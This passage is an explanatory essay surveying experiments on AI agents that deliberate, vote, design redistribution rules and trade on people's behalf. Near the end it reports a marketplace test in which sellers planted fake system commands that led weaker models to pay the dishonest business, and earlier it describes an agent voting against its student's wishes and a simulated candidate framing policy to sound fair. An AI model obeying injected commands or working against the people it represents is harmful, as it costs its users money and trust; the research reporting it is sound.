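Speaking last in each round instead of first added another 1.8 points. The main experiment, which included 5,947 deliberations and models from five companies, found the same pattern. In that experiment, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least.

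These effects are large compared with the 6.2 points that an agent gained just by being present. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent could get considerably more out of the process than someone who didn't. If everyone learned how, the advantage would presumably cancel out, leaving longer and less cooperative discussions. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns that it can use at any point, but they haven't tested this.

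More reassuringly, agents that exaggerated their persona's numbers did no better than agents that stated them accurately, and did worse in the main experiment. More calculated exaggeration might still give an agent an advantage.

### What 68 and 82 per cent measure

The researchers then ran an experiment with 746 people in the United States. Everyone tried three ways of setting a budget, each on a different topic. In one, they took part in the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, the baseline, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single model.

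Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the baseline and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. On a satisfaction questionnaire, direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations above the baseline and the agents scored 0.26 above it. On questions about whether the procedure was fair, direct discussion scored about 0.30 above the baseline and the agents about 0.25. The remaining difference in fairness was not statistically significant.

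The agents did less well on the other measures of satisfaction. On the ten-point scale, they closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or 53 per cent. They closed about 40 per cent of the gap in ratings people gave during each process. All these figures measure how people felt about the process, not what share of a person's influence an agent preserves or how often it gets their views right.

In the "direct discussion", participants also talked only with AI agents, four of them, that played other people. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent to a discussion with other people, but they were guessing, since they hadn't tried such a discussion.

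Inaccuracy doesn't seem to explain why people preferred to speak for themselves. They generally thought their agents represented them accurately, and controlling for perceived accuracy left the satisfaction gap almost unchanged. Some complained of having no agency, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. So users may well choose less cooperative agents, the kind that gained influence at other people's expense in the simulations.

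### Teaching an agent how to vote

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a more direct test of accuracy, in a class of 30 Stanford undergraduates. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why. The following week, each student discussed their views with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agents then voted on the same proposals and matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

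Two students' agents got all ten right. One student noticed, after about twenty questions, that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, and asked it for ten questions it expected her to find really hard. The other answered only a few questions but told his agent to challenge his answers and make him defend them.

The instructors estimated the chance of getting two perfect scores by coin-tossing at about 1 in 4,600, but the agents did better than coin-tossing on average. If each agent had a 62 per cent chance of getting each vote right, two or more of the 30 would get perfect scores about once in 40 tries. That still suggests some interviews worked better than others, though ten votes per student is a small test. It would also help to know how often the students would have repeated their own votes a week later.

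Predicting better than a coin toss is also a low bar. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used a higher one, with data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of the volunteers' choices predicted the rest more accurately than a simple rule that assumes left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's.

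Good predictions of the total vote can hide bad predictions about individuals. If agents wrongly record 100 pensioners as supporting a plan and 100 students as opposing it, the errors cancel and the result looks right. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) warns that such errors can be concentrated in particular groups of voters.

The Stanford class then put its agents into a simulated legislature, where they could pay each other in tokens for votes on three proposals. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about and used the tokens to buy votes on the other two, as the student would have wanted. Another voted against every one of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. Many agents bribed others that were already voting their way. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little at stake.

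Almost none of the agents had been built with information about how much their students cared about each issue, or what the students would give up on one issue to win on another. Neither a list of yes and no votes nor a ranking contains this information. One student, whose agent changed sides on the proposal she cared about most, suspected she hadn't taught it how strongly she held her view.

### How many people want one

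In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey of people in 69 countries, 26.6 per cent said they would be comfortable with an AI representing their arguments, but only 9.5 per cent would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7 per cent wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. Another 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide for them and 8.4 per cent wanted another person to, so distrust of AI does not fully explain the reluctance to delegate.

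The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that, in an earlier round, about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask permission before high-stakes actions, even if this makes them slower. Trust in AI's judgment is low in the United States, where YouGov (2026) found that 23 per cent of adults trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32 per cent to make unbiased ones.

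Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* found that 41 per cent of likely US voters under 40 supported giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy, which seems to point the other way. But the poll, sponsored by the Heartland Institute, asked about replacing most lawmakers with one system, and people can think badly of politicians without wanting an agent to attend meetings for them.

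### Delegating or taking part

The best argument for AI representatives is that attention is scarce. No one can follow every decision that affects them, and citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. Low and Duys would use agents to represent people who would otherwise be absent, not to replace people who already take part.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) object in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that people form their views partly by taking part in deliberation. When people discuss an issue, they learn about it, come across concerns they hadn't considered, have to justify themselves to others and often change their minds. Enríquez and colleagues would use AI to summarize, translate and moderate, so that more people can deliberate for themselves. *Agora* (2026) adds that finding consensus is a skill people learn through practice, and explores using AI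 to teach it.

This objection also makes faithful representation harder. If a tenant would have changed her mind halfway through the meeting, an agent that sticks to her original view produces a different outcome than she would have, and so misrepresents her by Jarrett and colleagues' definition. A faithful agent would have to predict when she would change her mind, and none of these experiments tested that. Even if it predicted correctly, she would be left with a compromise without having heard the arguments that would have persuaded her.

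People might make up for some of this by following their agent's discussion. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and by 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. Part of both changes may just be people answering the same question differently the second time. These participants also followed the process closely enough to rate it as it went on, whereas Habermolt's agents mostly work while their users are away.

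Agents therefore look most useful for decisions on which someone already has a settled view but would otherwise have no say, and least useful for new and complicated questions, on which there may be no view yet to pass on. People also stay away for reasons other than lack of time. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 48.7 per cent said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything, and an agent can't help with that unless someone acts on the views it passes on.

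### When users can really correct an agent

Low and Duys designed the revision step, in which users revise their agents' opinions, as an afterthought, but came to think it was the most important part of Habermolt. Without revision, an agent may reflect the company that built its model more than the person it represents. Yet of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own software, only 8 had ever revised one.

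Users made few corrections, often to tone down absolute claims. For example, AI as "essential" infrastructure became "supporting" infrastructure. One user objected to an agent's opinion in favour of world government, saying that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its new version but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but not what the agent has already said in similar deliberations. Users of the busiest agents therefore have the most to fix by hand. The platform also can't tell whether the agent was wrong or the user changed their mind.

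To bring people back, Habermolt sends them a weekly email about the action by their agent that is most likely to have misrepresented them. An AI model chooses the action by comparing what the agent did with the stored memory, so it will miss errors in the memory itself.

People may also fail to notice when an agent misstates their views. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of participants' answers to political questions, and found that false beliefs about one's earlier views can change those views lastingly. In a similar experiment during a Swedish election, 92 per cent of participants accepted and endorsed altered answers, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. So a user's approval of what an agent wrote for them is weak evidence that the agent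 was right, and the user may even adopt the agent's mistake as their own view.

It would be safer to ask people what they think before showing them how the agent voted, as the Stanford class did. A platform could pick ten of an agent's votes at random each year and have the user vote on the same questions without seeing the agent's choices. An agent that was right 62 per cent of the time would get about four of the ten wrong, which most people would notice. The check takes the same time whether the agent casts fifty votes a year or five thousand.

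Users also need to be able to act on what they find. The Stanford students could read their agents' reasoning during the simulation, but they couldn't veto a vote, and the software enforced every deal. Habermolt users can change almost anything, but nothing depends on the result, which Low and Duys think is why so few do. A better test would involve a decision that matters to the users and give them time to overrule their agents before it takes effect.

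## A redistribution rule designed by AI and put to a vote

Participants in the DeepMind and Habermolt experiments knew that their agreements would have no practical effect. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people cast votes that affected their pay. The researchers trained an AI system at DeepMind to design a rule for sharing out money, solely to win votes from the people who would play under it. This approach, which they call Democratic AI, is appealing because they didn't have to decide what a fair division would be.

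### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds of a game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive a smaller amount, such as 4 (in some games all four receive 10). Everyone privately chooses how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

The researchers started with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule holds people responsible for their choices but not for how much they started with, so it looks at the fraction of their coins that each player contributed. If $c_i$ is player $i$'s contribution, $e_i$ is the amount they started with and $C$ is the total of all contributions, the player receives

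$$y_i = 1.6\,C\cdot\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{c_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose player A contributes 5 of 10 coins, B and C each contribute all 4 of theirs, and D contributes 2 of 4. The fund grows from 15 coins to 24.

| | Keeps | Egalitarian payout | Total | Liberal egalitarian payout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
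| D | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Under the egalitarian rule, D finishes ahead of B and C by contributing less. Players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell over the rounds.

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards B and C, but A puts in 5 coins and gets 4 back. If the others contribute the same amounts, A does best by keeping all 10 coins. The fund would then be 16 coins instead of 24, and B and C would get 6.4 each instead of 8. In the experiment, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others had less. The libertarian rule avoids this problem because everyone profits from contributing, but it leaves the players very unequal.

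### Training a system to win votes

Training the system on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers used data from about 4,000 pilot participants to build simulated players. These were neural networks that predicted a player's next contribution from what everyone had contributed and received so far.

The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much they had received relative to their starting coins. A simulated player therefore chose rule 1 over rule 2 with probability

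$$P(\text{rule 1}) = \sigma\big(1.4\,(R_1 - R_2)\big), \qquad R = \sum_{\text{rounds}} \frac{y_i}{e_i}$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who started each round with 4 coins and received 4 more coins over the whole game under rule 1 would vote for it 80 per cent of the time. Someone who started with 10 would need 10 more coins. A coin therefore bought more support when it went to a poorer player.

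Another neural network learned to divide the fund by adjusting its payouts to win more votes in simulated games against the liberal egalitarian rule. That rule had beaten every blend of the three philosophical rules in a tournament. The researchers deliberately gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule easier to describe and stopped it from tracking individual players.

The rule the AI found resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. If D had put in one coin instead of two, the liberal egalitarian rule would still have paid D about two coins, while the AI's rule would probably have paid almost nothing.

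### How people voted

New participants played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted on which to use in a final paid block. Each rule's chance of being chosen equaled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

| Alternative to the AI's rule | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
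| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal games. When everyone started with 10 coins, the AI's rule got 64.5 per cent of the vote. It won those votes by overpaying generous players, which probably helped people learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile. In the most unequal games, where redistribution mattered most, it got 47.4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie with a rule philosophers already had.

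The referees were 61 former players who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for every vote they won. They responded less than the AI did to what people contributed, and gave poorer players too little credit for putting in most of what they had. Players weren't told who had designed each rule, so the result doesn't show whether people would accept a rule they knew came from an AI.

### When the designers choose the goal

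Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) at the software company Salesforce had earlier taken the opposite approach and chosen the goal themselves. In *The AI Economist*, they trained a planner to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Its agents gather wood and stone, trade and build houses, and some earn more per house than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue.

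Each agent learns to maximize its own after-tax income minus the effort of working. The planner learns to maximize equality times productivity, where equality is based on the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) and productivity is total income. If both learned from scratch at once, neither could learn how to respond to the other's behaviour. The researchers therefore trained the agents first in an economy without taxes, then gradually raised the limit on tax rates.

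The planner scored 16 per cent higher than a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. Equality was 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower than with no taxes. The planner still scored higher than the formula even though the agents learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income.

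These gains depend on the goal. In a later paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) also tried maximizing the agents' average utility, with extra weight on low earners. A simplified version of the US tax system always did worse than the Saez rates on that measure, though it often did better on equality times productivity. The choice of goal can therefore determine which existing tax system looks best, even before any AI is trained. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking also depends on the simulation leaving out some behaviour. Real taxpayers can move abroad, for example.

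The 2020 paper also describes tests in which people recruited online worked under a fixed tax schedule from the project. In a test with 58 participants, the schedule roughly matched the Saez rates on equality times productivity. In another test with 51 other participants, it beat all the alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to people with less money. But the human version had no trading, because the team couldn't find an interface for it that people could use easily. Participants also often blocked each other's way to resources, which the simulated agents hadn't learned to do.

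### When people vote on the goal

In Social Environment Design, a framework from 2024, people vote on what economic policy should aim for. For example, a country might vote on whether its tax system should maximize total income, narrow the gap between rich and poor, or help the poorest as much as possible. An AI planner then searches for the policy that best serves the chosen aim, testing each one on simulated citizens who adapt to it.

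This leaves the value judgment to the public and the technical problem to the AI, but voters may not foresee what a goal implies. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design* that the original AI Economist set marginal tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes. Low earners still gained overall because they got an equal share of the revenue, but someone who had voted for "equality times productivity" might be shocked by that tax bill.

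The advantage of Democratic AI, by contrast, is that people can judge a rule by living under it, without knowing what goal it serves. That is easy in a game that takes half an hour, but a country can't spend ten years under each of two tax systems before it votes. Voters could instead choose a goal, then vote on the policy the AI designs for it after seeing the policy's predicted effects on different households. Social Environment Design is still a research framework with a list of open problems, so nobody yet knows how well voters would handle either task.

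### Minorities with something to withhold

Rewarding a system for votes can lead it to sacrifice a minority, and one of the rules that Koster and colleagues tested came close to doing so. That rule, which was trained on simulated players who were purely self-interested, paid mainly the three poorer players in unequal games and neglected the richer one. Real players in the richer position soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off, and most participants preferred the other rule.

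The richer player was protected by having coins that the others needed, but a poor minority wouldn't have this protection. If three players started with 10 coins each and one with 2, the three would lose little under a rule that neglected the fourth player's interests. The experiments never included such a group, though it may be the more important case if AI leaves many people without wages.

The researchers acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They consider this less serious for redistribution, because disadvantaged people usually outnumber advantaged ones. They also suggest that designers could build protections for minorities into the training goal, as many countries do in law. That seems right, but somebody would have to choose the protections, and Democratic AI was supposed to spare researchers from making choices about fairness.

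*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language models played workers who elected one of themselves to set taxes each year. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and exploited the third, who ended up about 25 per cent worse off. In a society of 100, the leader changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of each leader's policy.

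### Simulated citizens

All these methods need simulated people who respond to a new policy as real people would. People voted against the rule trained on self-interested players, which suggests that human data helps, at least when players start out unequal. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

Language models are a cheaper substitute. Karten and colleagues gave a small Llama model descriptions of different workers, based on US census data, and had it choose how many hours each would work. But *General Social Agents* (2025) found that AI agents without special tuning poorly predicted how people divide money in three-player games. In most of these games, people split fairly evenly between the two options while the agents strongly favoured one, and the agents' predictions were off by 26 percentage points on average. Newer models may do better, but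 a planner is likely to search for policies unlike anything in the models' training data, where errors are hardest to detect.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a related paradox. Designing a good rule requires knowing how people would behave under it, but researchers can only observe them under older rules. A method called HCMD-zero addresses this by repeatedly testing new rules on people. It starts with a random rule, has people vote between two runs of it, trains a better rule on simulated copies of those people, and then tests the new rule on a fresh group. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

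Returning to human participants creates a different opportunity for manipulation, because people who know that a system will learn from their behaviour may change how they play to influence the final rule. Tacchetti and colleagues say the process is not guaranteed to withstand this.

### Winning votes without helping voters

The voters in the 2022 experiment were hard to mislead. They had played ten rounds under each rule and knew what they had earned. The AI couldn't talk to them, so it could win votes only by changing the payouts.

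An AI system that also explained or promoted its policies could also win votes by making them sound appealing. In the simulated elections run by Karten and colleagues, candidates published their reasoning along with their platforms. One planned to offer lower taxes on middle incomes because this "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". The candidate was a language model acting out a political contest, but its reasoning shows how a candidate can benefit from the way a policy sounds. Even without persuasion, a system trained on votes could learn to deliver benefits before an election and put off the costs until afterwards. The investment game couldn't reveal this, because what players did in one round had no effect on how many coins they received in the next.

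Koster and colleagues reply that they don't support "AI government". They see Democratic AI as a way to develop policies, with elected representatives then deciding whether to implement them. This would give people a chance to reject a bad proposal. But politicians also want votes, so they may not look very hard for flaws in a policy designed to be popular.

### Later experiments

In a newer paper, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximize a measure of welfare instead of votes. In their game, the planner hands out money from a common pool. Players decide how much to return, and what they return grows by 40 per cent. The game ends if the pool runs out. The measure of welfare was the total amount that players kept over the whole game.

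In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Equal handouts usually emptied the pool. When handouts were proportional to what each player had last returned, 60 per cent of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who received little could return little, and so received even less the next time.

The AI's rule produced about 150 per cent more money for players than the proportional rule, with much less inequality. It was more generous when the pool was full, and it often cut off players who returned too little but soon let them back in. Its advantage was smaller in keeping all four players active to the end, which happened in about 36 per cent of games, compared with 30 per cent under a simple mixture of equal and proportional handouts.

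The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. The simpler rule sustained the pool just as well, and players liked it more. Adopting such a rule seems a better model for public policy than letting the neural network decide, because people can read, debate and amend it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) takes the same approach to a game in which players share resources with their neighbours in a network. The AI planner's strategy reduces to simple rules that protect poorly connected players from poverty traps, reward contributions by moderately connected players, and prevent the best connected from accumulating too much.

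None of these systems has set a real tax or divided a real public budget. Zheng and colleagues declined to endorse their tax schedule for use in a real economy, and a follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), rules out using its simulated policies for actual policymaking. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues still described most work in the field as proof of concept. The people who voted on the 2022 rule could earn at most £8 and could not propose a rule of their own.

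## AI agents that buy and sell for people: Project Deal

A group that votes on how to share money has to settle on one rule, but people in a market can end up with different things without a collective decision, because each trade requires only a willing buyer and a willing seller. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office.

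### Four markets with the same goods

Anthropic's Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold. Equal budgets weakened the usual link between wealth and influence in a market, though some people still had better things to sell.

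The agents met on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary English. No human approved the deals, and the agents couldn't consult their principals during a negotiation. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

Four of these markets ran at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't find out which until they had filled in a survey. Because the models in the mixed markets were assigned at random, Opus users were no more likely than Haiku users to own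 better goods or have more realistic prices in mind.

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants were mostly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

### What a stronger agent was worth

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. To estimate the effect on prices, Anthropic compared sales of the same item across markets. An Opus agent got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates are less certain than the count of deals because the agents chose whom to trade with, and Opus may have found better trading partners.

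If a buyer and a seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two estimated effects on price nearly cancel, and the price rises by 23 cents. So the price advantage comes almost entirely at the other person's expense. It would disappear if everyone upgraded, though everyone would then be paying for the better model.

Extra deals could be a real gain, since a voluntary trade normally benefits both sides. But Opus agents may have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of about 196 each, and the real market, in which everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer than that.

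### What people noticed

In the survey, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

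Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realize they are losing out. This seems likely, because someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't usually find out that another agent would have got $65. The rankings are weaker evidence, because with only 28 people they are compatible with anything from no preference to nearly four in five people preferring Opus. Someone could also sensibly prefer the market where they got the things they most wanted, even if they paid a few dollars more.

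If people can't tell that their agent is weak, they have no reason to switch to a better one, so one of the main ways markets correct problems stops working.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found no significant effect on sale prices after accounting for sellers' asking prices. The sellers who gave this instruction had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and their items sold for about $6 more. They were no more likely to sell their items, and buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less.

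The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee's agent negotiated throughout as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Perhaps a tougher tone doesn't change what another agent will accept, especially when that agent can trade with someone else. In the budget deliberations run by Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, uncooperative agents gained influence, but no participant could opt out of the shared budget. The Anthropic sample was also small enough to miss a modest effect.

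### The second snowboard

One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had worked out his taste remarkably well from a short interview, but it missed that he had no use for another one. Asking him to approve the purchase would probably have prevented the mistake, but even a perfect ranking of every item for sale wouldn't have, because how much someone wants a thing depends on what they already have.

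Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. They also ranked ten books, and their agents tried to predict the rankings. The agents put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The Stanford students' agents were about as accurate.

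Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented. Making the agents better negotiators wouldn't fix that lack of knowledge. When the researchers reran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Both experiments used Anthropic's own staff, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. They probably trust AI more than most people do, and they were trading cheap second-hand goods with colleagues. No business took part, and nobody had much reason to deceive anyone. Anthropic also sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that better models get better results.

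### When people will delegate

The economic case for such agents rests on transaction costs, the costs of finding other parties, reaching a deal and enforcing it. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that these costs help explain why people organize work inside firms instead of buying everything on the market. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically, because searching, comparing and haggling mostly take time and attention.

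They think people will delegate because an agent may make a better decision, or because it may make a similar or even worse one with far less effort. Saving effort could justify letting an agent that is right 61 per cent of the time choose a free book, but not a house. They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay human intermediaries, as in housing and recruitment, and where preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how quickly it sells, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting, light, noise and dozens of other things.

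Capable agents could also make new market designs practical, such as deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each jobseeker applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. When the process ends, no jobseeker and employer would both rather have each other than the match they got, and jobseekers can't gain by lying about their rankings. Few markets use it because people would have to rank a huge number of options. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could produce these rankings from a conversation. But the guarantee applies only to the rankings that the agents submit, so it is of little use if those rankings are often wrong.

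Early field data suggests slow adoption. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that 6.1 per cent of users on one shopping platform had adopted its assistant by July 2025. Adopters tended to be older and were more often women. They also spent more than twice as long on the platform as other users, so the customers most attached to the platform were the most likely to adopt an assistant it controls.

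### Who owns the agent

Shahidi and colleagues call an assistant like this a "bowling-shoe" agent, because users borrow it from the platform where they use it. The alternative is a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's preferences from one site to another. A platform's agent is easier to set up and can use the platform's data, but it may steer users towards the platform's preferred sellers and ignore offers elsewhere. Users don't see the options it leaves out. Platforms can also block outside agents or give them worse access, leaving users with little choice.

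Ownership also affects what agents cost. Copying software costs almost nothing, so many agents might be free and funded by advertising, which would give their owners a reason to steer users toward advertisers' products. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, providers could charge more for important negotiations. Two people using the same model could then have agents of very unequal ability.

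Even perfectly loyal agents can leave everyone worse off by causing congestion. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, it makes sense for each jobseeker to send hundreds. Employers then sort through far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. One remedy is a small charge. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets websites charge AI agents for collecting their pages. A charge on job applications would discourage careless ones, but it would also deter poor applicants more than rich ones.

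According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), current technical standards let agents reach a service, pay for it and prove who they are, but don't determine who gets something that many agents want. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a fair way to decide. But an auction favours whoever has the most money, unless people start with similar budgets, as they did in Project Deal.

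### How agents choose among offers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents played customers looking for a meal or a contractor, and the businesses competing for them. Each customer's agent tried to maximize

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price paid and $V$ is what meeting the customer's need is worth, set at twice the average price of the items they wanted. $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a meal usually costs $11, finding it for $10 at a restaurant with the required outdoor seating is worth $12 to the customer. Buying it for $10 somewhere without outdoor seating is worth −$10.

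When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models did worse, but they still beat picking the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total welfare fell by about 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is partly because the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. Every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

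A market's operator could reduce this bias by collecting offers for a few minutes and showing them together in random order. Newer models may also wait for more offers. But other simulations suggest that agents can also concentrate trade. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared simulated markets with an earlier experiment on people and found that a larger share of agents than of people took part, but the agents bought from fewer sellers.

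Weaker agents were also easier to cheat. The researchers had some businesses invent awards, spread false warnings about competitors, or add text to their descriptions that looked like a system command to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but the fake commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Someone with a weak agent could therefore lose much more than the few dollars at stake in Project Deal.

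### When sellers respond

Early users' savings may not last once businesses adapt. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a randomized field trial in which a shopping tool that showed the full price eliminated most of what its users would have overpaid because of hidden fees. The trial couldn't show what would happen if sellers changed their prices, so Huang and Xiao simulated this with language models playing 200 car renters and six rental companies.

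The companies advertised a daily rate of about $70, below their cost of $80, and made up the difference with a refuelling fee and an add-on that customers paid for unless they cancelled it. Half the renters then got an assistant that could cancel the add-on for them. When the companies couldn't respond, this saved its users an average of $13.70 a day. When the companies could respond, they cut the fees and raised the daily rate, and the saving fell to $8.70. Of this, $3.70 came from assistants making sure their users got a car, since renters without an assistant sometimes didn't finish booking and had to take taxis.

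Higher daily rates could have hurt people without assistants. A simpler model predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day, but in the main simulation they paid $0.38 more, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result depended on the sellers, because in another version, where companies defended large fees against customers who didn't read contracts, people without assistants paid $5.60 more.

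The assistants were nearly as useful when they could only give advice. Renters cancelled the add-on in time on 36 per cent of rentals without help, 93 per cent with advice and 97 per cent when the assistant could cancel it for them. If real people behaved like these simulated renters, they could keep the final say and still cancel almost as often. But the simulated renters read contract terms on 82.5 per cent of days, whereas studies of real shoppers find that at most 1 per cent open a software licence. And if a company accepted cancellations only by phone, even renters with an assistant cancelled in time on just 13 per cent of rentals. Banning such obstacles might help people more than giving them better agents.

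### Loyalty, minimum quality and mediators

Doctors and lawyers often know much more than the people they serve, who can't easily check their advice, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies this idea to conversational AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that secretly tells its agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A human agent who followed such an instruction would breach the duty of loyalty, and the paper argues that AI agents should be loyal to their users except where this would break the law.

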